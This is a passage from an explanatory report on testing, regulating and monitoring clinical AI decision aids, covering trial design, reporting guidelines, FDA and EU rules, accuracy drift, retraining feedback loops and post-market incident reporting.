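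A trial can be much smaller if it measures a more common outcome. To detect a fall in wrong treatments from 40% to 35%, a trial would need about 1,500 patients per arm if outcomes were independent. With 90 patients per clinician and the same ρ of 0.01, it would need about 2,800. But clinicians' habits often vary more than their patients' outcomes do, so ρ may be higher. With a ρ of 0.05, the trial would need about 8,000 patients per arm.

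*AI as an intervention* argues that developers should choose a main measure of success that is relevant to patients' outcomes. For a sepsis aid, they could reasonably measure how quickly patients receive antibiotics, if faster treatment saves lives. Clinicians' agreement with the aid is a poor measure because it can rise when they follow bad advice.

The measure should also be independent of the text that the aid helped to write. The Nigerian study, for example, used laboratory tests and the physicians' own examinations, which cost more than a review of notes but can show whether a plan would have suited the patient.

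Many trials have measured results that are easier to improve than patients' health. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 trials, most of them at a single centre, and found that 70 (81%) reported success on their main measure, usually diagnostic yield or performance. A trial can succeed on such a measure because endoscopists find more small polyps, without showing that fewer patients develop cancer. The 81% may also overstate the success rate, because researchers are less likely to publish trials that fail.

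### What researchers should report about human use

DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, is a guideline for reporting early studies of clinical AI in patient care, such as a small supervised launch. Under the guideline, researchers should describe the users and their training, how the aid presented its output, how often people used the aid, and whether they used it as intended. Researchers should also report how easy the aid was to use, how users' performance changed with practice, how often users agreed with the output, and why they departed from it or changed their minds because of it.

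CONSORT-AI, which Liu and colleagues published in 2020, adds AI items to an older checklist for reporting randomised trials. The items on human use cover the expertise users needed, how the aid fitted into the trial's setting and how its output contributed to decisions. The checklist also calls for an analysis of the AI's errors. Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI in the Kenyan trial.

Neither guideline explicitly requires separate results for right and wrong advice. Researchers following DECIDE-AI could report that clinicians agreed with the aid in 85% of cases without showing whether the clinicians followed its errors. The guidelines also cover how studies are reported rather than how they are designed, so a trial too small to detect any plausible benefit can follow CONSORT-AI in full.

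### US rules

Some aids reach patients without any regulator's review. The Kenyan device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so Penda did not need the regulator's permission for the trial.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision aids from the rules for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this law in its guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). An aid for clinicians is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

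- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
- It supports the clinician's decision with recommendations and does not replace her judgement.
- It lets her review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Under these criteria, the FDA (2026) treats software that marks mammograms as a device, while an allergy warning in a prescribing system can be exempt. The agency discusses automation bias, including errors of commission and omission, under the fourth criterion. It reasons that urgency worsens the bias because clinicians have no time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot meet this criterion, so a sepsis alert would normally be a device.

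The previous guidance, from 2022, discussed automation bias under the third criterion, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley. National Law Review reports that the FDA also removed most of the wording under which time-critical software automatically failed that criterion. This changes little in practice, because such software still fails the fourth criterion.

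More importantly, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for aids that give a single recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the aid meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic and software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, as QRISK2 does. National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will decide whether only one option is appropriate.

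The FDA's guidance recommends that developers describe how they validated the software, and notes that they may in some cases need usability testing to check that clinicians can review the basis of its advice. It does not require evidence of how well clinicians perform when using the software. Clinicians who can review the basis of bad advice may still accept it. In the experiment by Jabbour's team, heatmaps meant to explain the models' advice did little to protect clinicians from biased models.

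The evidence required for decision aids that are medical devices depends on the type of device. The FDA's regulation on medical image analysers, which covers software that marks suspicious areas on scans, requires developers to show that the software helps clinicians read scans better. Developers can meet this requirement by showing an average improvement, without reporting how clinicians respond when the software is wrong.

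### EU rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include medical software that is itself a device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. The article also names automation bias and requires providers to enable these people to remain aware of it, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

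Article 14 does not require evidence of how clinicians perform with the aid either. A provider might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning and a training module, but flawed advice still misled trained physicians in the first trial by Qazi's group. EU device law separately requires a clinical evaluation, but whether that evaluation compares clinicians with and without the aid depends largely on what the manufacturer claims about the aid.

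The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS gives the same date for AI in medical devices. The regulation also lets providers test these systems in real-world conditions before release, subject to safeguards and existing device law.

Systems already on the market by the 2028 date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older decision aid for years without Article 14 ever applying to it.

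## Monitoring a tool after release

Even a well-run trial tests an aid only at certain hospitals, for a limited time and usually with one version of the software. After release, patients and their records change, developers update the software, and clinicians change how they use the aid. An aid's accuracy can drift, meaning it changes over time even though nobody has changed the model.

### Three things that change

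The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first Epic sepsis model before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients flagged each day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

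Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more of them may have needed attention. A jump in alerts is therefore an early, easily measured sign that something has changed, but someone still has to investigate the cause.

Records can change even if patients don't. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that has learned to treat an order for a lactate test as a warning sign, because doctors order the test when they suspect sepsis. If the hospital starts testing more patients routinely, an order no longer means that a doctor suspects sepsis, and the model becomes less accurate.

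A software update can turn an aid into a substantially different product. Reuters reports that in 2021 the maker of TruDi, the navigation system for sinus surgery, added a machine-learning algorithm to the device, which had been on sale for about three years. Surgeons could not rely on their experience with the older version to judge when the new one was likely to be wrong. Updates to LLMs may be harder to notice, because a supplier can change the model without changing the interface.

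How clinicians use an aid can change just as quickly. Emergency physicians used SHAKED, their LLM system, less and less over four weeks, whereas officers at Penda left fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching. Over a longer period, clinicians may also lose some of the skill they need to notice an aid's errors.

### How a successful alert makes its model look worse

Suppose an alert flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, so its positive predictive value is 30%. Doctors treat all 1,000, and the treatment prevents 150 of the 300 deteriorations, so the hospital records only the other 150. An analyst who calculates the positive predictive value from these records gets 15%, although the model has not changed.

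Apparent sensitivity falls too. If the model misses another 100 patients who deteriorate, it flags 300 of the 400 who would deteriorate without treatment, or 75%. Treatment prevents half of the flagged cases, so the records contain 250 cases, of which the model flagged 150, or 60%. A more effective treatment makes the model look even worse. If treatment prevented 90% of the flagged cases, the apparent positive predictive value would be 3%.

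The records would look the same if the treatment did nothing but the patients had changed, so that only 150 of the 1,000 would have deteriorated without it. Withdrawing the alert would then do no harm, whereas in the first case it would lead to 150 more deteriorations. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst needs to know what happens to similar patients when nobody acts on an alert.

### Retraining on altered records

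Developers often respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on recent records. In the example, 15% of patients of this kind deteriorated in those records. If the hospital sends alerts for patients with a predicted risk above 20%, the retrained model no longer flags these patients. Doctors who depend on the alert stop treating them early, and the number who deteriorate returns to 300.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this problem with records from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American health systems. They varied how often clinicians acted on a model's predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. After being retrained once, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. It therefore raised more false alarms while identifying the same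 share of the patients who would die.

Using one model can also distort the data another relies on. When Vaid and colleagues built the mortality model after a kidney-injury model was in simulated use, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% specificity. Treatment that prevents kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so early signs of kidney injury become less useful for predicting death. When the two models started at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital that monitors each aid separately could easily miss the cause.

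These losses are simulated. Their size in a real hospital depends on how often clinicians follow the model and how well treatment works, and both are rarely known in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every situation, and they suggest that hospitals may have to record when clinicians use a model. Such a record would at least let developers separate the patients whose care the model might have changed from the rest.

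Retraining did help in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, which tested a model that predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit. The researchers trained the model on records from 2016 and 2017, then applied it to records from 2018 to 2023. Its average accuracy was 83.0% without retraining and 85.9% with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months brought no further gain. This result probably differs from Vaid's because nobody tries to prevent an admission in response to a model's prediction, so the recent records still showed what the model was meant to learn.

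The same study shows why a hospital needs more than one measure of accuracy. The original model ranked patients slightly better in the later years than in its training data (area under the curve of 0.875, compared with 0.860). But its average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.4. A model can rank patients correctly even when its estimates are all too high or too low, but a manager staffing beds needs accurate estimates.

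### Accurate predictions that cause harm

An aid can be unsafe even if its accuracy stays stable. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023 preprint, published 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people with advanced cancer. It treats only those whom a model predicts will survive six months. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

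The table adds invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Survive six months, all treated | Survive six months, model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60 | 60 (still treated) |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 | 20 (no longer treated) |
| Area under the curve | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's area under the curve rises because the two groups now differ more. A monitoring team that looked only at this measure would conclude the model had improved.

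The team would notice a problem if it also checked calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match what happens. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% survived. But calibration is also poor in the sepsis-style example above, where the model predicted a rate of 30% and treatment reduced it to 15%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model can stay well calibrated after release only if it changes no treatment decisions or changes them only where treatment makes no difference. Poor calibration is therefore a reason to investigate, but a team that finds perfect calibration may have an aid with no effect on outcomes.

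The proof assumes that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the model adds a single yes-or-no characteristic. Real treatment policies are more complicated, so the result shows what can happen but not how often it does. The paper recommends randomising which clinicians have access to the model, as the Kenyan trial of AI Consult did.

### What to monitor

A hospital can use five kinds of data to monitor how an aid affects decisions, in addition to routine checks on the aid's inputs and number of alerts.

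| Measure | How to collect it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right and wrong advice | Independent review of a sample of cases | Over-reliance and under-reliance |
| Overrides, with reasons | A short list of reasons and a text box | False alerts, faulty inputs, advice that comes too late |
| Time to action | Time stamps for the alert, the response and the treatment | Ignored alerts, or approval without reading |
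| Unaided performance | Regular sessions with the aid off | Loss of skill |
| Patient outcomes | Records and follow-up, separately for each site | Benefit or harm |

Many suppliers can easily report the acceptance rate, which is the share of advice that clinicians follow, but a good tool and one that clinicians trust too much can have the same rate. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 pieces of advice at each of two hospitals, and 900 of each 1,000 are right. At the first hospital, clinicians accept 95% of the right advice and 45% of the wrong advice. At the second, they accept 90% of both. Both hospitals report an acceptance rate of 90%, but clinicians follow 45 pieces of wrong advice at the first and 90 at the second.

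If the aid then gets worse and only 800 pieces of advice are right, the acceptance rate falls to 85% at the first hospital but stays at 90% at the second. A steady acceptance rate can therefore mean that clinicians haven't noticed the decline.

To separate right advice from wrong, reviewers should judge a sample of cases without seeing the aid's output or the clinician's decision. The sample has to be fairly large and include patients for whom the aid gave no alert, or the review will miss errors of omission. If 5% of the advice is wrong, a random sample of 800 cases contains about 40 cases of wrong advice. That is enough to estimate, to within about 15 percentage points, how often clinicians accept wrong advice. Reviewers can reduce the work by choosing extra cases in which an error is likely, such as those where a later test contradicted the aid, and weighting the results to correct for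 the extra cases.

Even this review includes cases in which the clinician would have made the same mistake without the tool. For a small random share of cases, the hospital could have clinicians record their own judgement before the software shows its advice, then measure how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing the advice.

Override reasons are most useful when several clinicians independently give the same one. If many choose "the patient's data are wrong", someone should check the inputs. Such a check might have exposed the QRISK2 fault sooner. But a clinician in a hurry may click the first reason on the list, so reviewers should compare some of the reasons with the records. They should also be careful with response times, because a doctor who accepts a long recommendation after two seconds has probably not read it, but two seconds may be enough to read a dose warning.

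Hospitals should examine outcomes at each site because a network-wide average can hide harm, as it did in the American trial of kidney-injury alerts.

### Withholding some alerts at random

An audit can establish whether a diagnosis was right, but not whether a patient treated after an alert would have deteriorated without the alert. One way to find out is to keep withholding a small share of alerts at random after the aid's release.

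In the example with 1,000 flagged patients, the software could show the alert for 900 and silently record it for the other 100. If those 100 get no early treatment, as would happen without the aid, about 30 (30%) deteriorate, compared with 135 of the 900 (15%). The hospital learns that the model's positive predictive value is still 30% and that the alert prevents about 15 events per 100 flagged patients, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 24. Developers can also use the 100 records to retrain the model without training it to rate high-risk patients as safe.

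The objection is that about 15 of the 100 patients deteriorate because the hospital hid a warning it already had. They are harmed for the benefit of later patients, and most of them would never know it.

The usual reply is that hospitals seldom know whether an alert helps. Many alerts reach the wards without a randomised trial, and the kidney-injury alert may have contributed to deaths at some hospitals. Patients without alerts still receive ordinary care and may be better off. If nobody measures the effect, a hospital may keep a harmful alert for years or switch off a useful one because its apparent accuracy has fallen.

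This reply is convincing while the benefit is uncertain, but it weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates. A hospital that has shown that an alert prevents deaths can't justify withholding it for one patient in ten indefinitely. It could withhold the alert only for patients just above the cut-off, for whom the benefit is least certain, or stop withholding it and resume only after a major change in the software or the patient population. An ethics board should approve the plan and set a rule for stopping. The board should not assume, as the boards for the kidney-injury trial did, that the risk is minimal.

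Withholding alerts also carries a risk that a trial with fully separate groups avoids. Clinicians who are used to alerts may treat the absence of one as reassurance, so a patient whose alert is hidden could do worse than if the hospital had no aid. This would also exaggerate the aid's benefit. Hospitals could largely avoid this problem by switching the aid off for a whole ward for a randomly chosen week and telling the staff.

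If withholding the tool's output is unacceptable, analysts can compare patients who score just below and just above its cut-off, as Fogliato and colleagues did with X-ray findings. This comparison doesn't change patients' care, but it measures the effect only in borderline cases and needs many of them.

### What incident reports and recalls capture

The FDA collects reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE. Of 266 reports about machine-learning devices between 2015 and October 2021, 184 concerned a single mammography device. In 82% of the reports, the main problem was in acquiring data, usually because of a mechanical or electrical failure, such as a scanner arm that moved by itself. Another 18 reports (7%) mainly concerned how people used a device, but 10 of those involved harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the other 248.

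Mistakes in use may not be much more dangerous than malfunctions. Manufacturers have to report some malfunctions even if nobody is hurt, but people have little reason to tell the FDA about a user's harmless mistake. Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports, and hospitals and other facilities filed 11.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five products accounted for over 98% of them. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional. Two reports recorded deaths, but nothing in either description indicated that the device was to blame. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), reviewers judged 108 of 429 reports possibly related to AI and could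 not tell for another 148.

When a clinician accepts an aid's wrong advice, the error is especially unlikely to reach such a database. Someone has to discover that the decision was wrong, which may take months, and then has to know that an aid was involved, although the record may contain only the clinician's diagnosis. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists failure to recognise a device's part in an event among the reasons that staff don't report it. The clinician may also see the mistake as her own. A clinician who rejects wrong advice knows about the error but has no injury to report.

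Many errors don't count as malfunctions either. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that estimates an 80% chance of a disease in a patient who turns out not to have it. The estimate may have been sound, since one in five such patients should not have the disease. If the software gives 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, but no single case shows this. No one files a report when doctors find an aid useless and stop looking at it.

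Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on changes in their training data and in the conditions of use. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* recommends borrowing from drug safety, where researchers also use observational data from large groups of patients. Both approaches would help detect faults that cannot be seen in individual cases.

Recalls are a stronger signal because a manufacturer has acknowledged a problem, but they are also incomplete. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls of 60 devices among 950 that the FDA had cleared. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and 43% came within a year of clearance. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The US health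 department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures. The study did not count software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, including any that corrected a faulty algorithm.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked recalls to earlier warnings. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices by August 2024. They had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in use (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). After adjustment, devices with reported problems had about three times the risk of recall, but this estimate is much less certain and its interval just includes no difference. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the researchers found no problem report in MAUDE and no safety notice in the European databases they searched. A hospital that waits for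 public warnings may therefore get none before a recall.

### US and EU duties

Under the US Medical Device Reporting regulation, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days but need not report malfunctions. Doctors' offices are exempt. Some decision aids don't meet the definition of a device, so these rules don't cover them.

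Recent US changes have mostly concerned device updates and manufacturers' internal procedures. In guidance completed at the end of 2024, which TechTarget notes is not binding, the FDA explained how manufacturers can get planned changes to an AI device approved in advance. Draft guidance from January 2025 encouraged manufacturers to plan how they would monitor performance after release, and in September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure that performance in practice. Since 2 February 2026, manufacturers have had to follow new quality rules based on the international standard ISO 13485, which requires them to collect feedback on devices in use. None of these measures requires hospitals to check how often their clinicians accept wrong advice.

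The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires more active monitoring. Manufacturers must collect data on a device's performance and safety throughout its life and regularly update their assessment of its benefits and risks. They must report most serious incidents within 15 days, deaths within 10 and serious threats to public health within 2. They must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk, so the rules at least cover faults that become apparent only across many incidents. They must publish a safety notice when they take corrective action.

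In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 15-day deadline to 30 days. Parts of Eudamed, the EU's device database, became compulsory on 28 May 2026, but the part for incident reports did not.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor performance throughout a system's life, and device manufacturers can build this into the monitoring they already do. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, including hospitals, to monitor their operation, keep their automatic logs for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents. Logs that record both the advice and the clinician's response would make it much easier to audit cases where the clinician accepted wrong advice. The postponement to August 2028 for AI medical devices applies to these requirements too.
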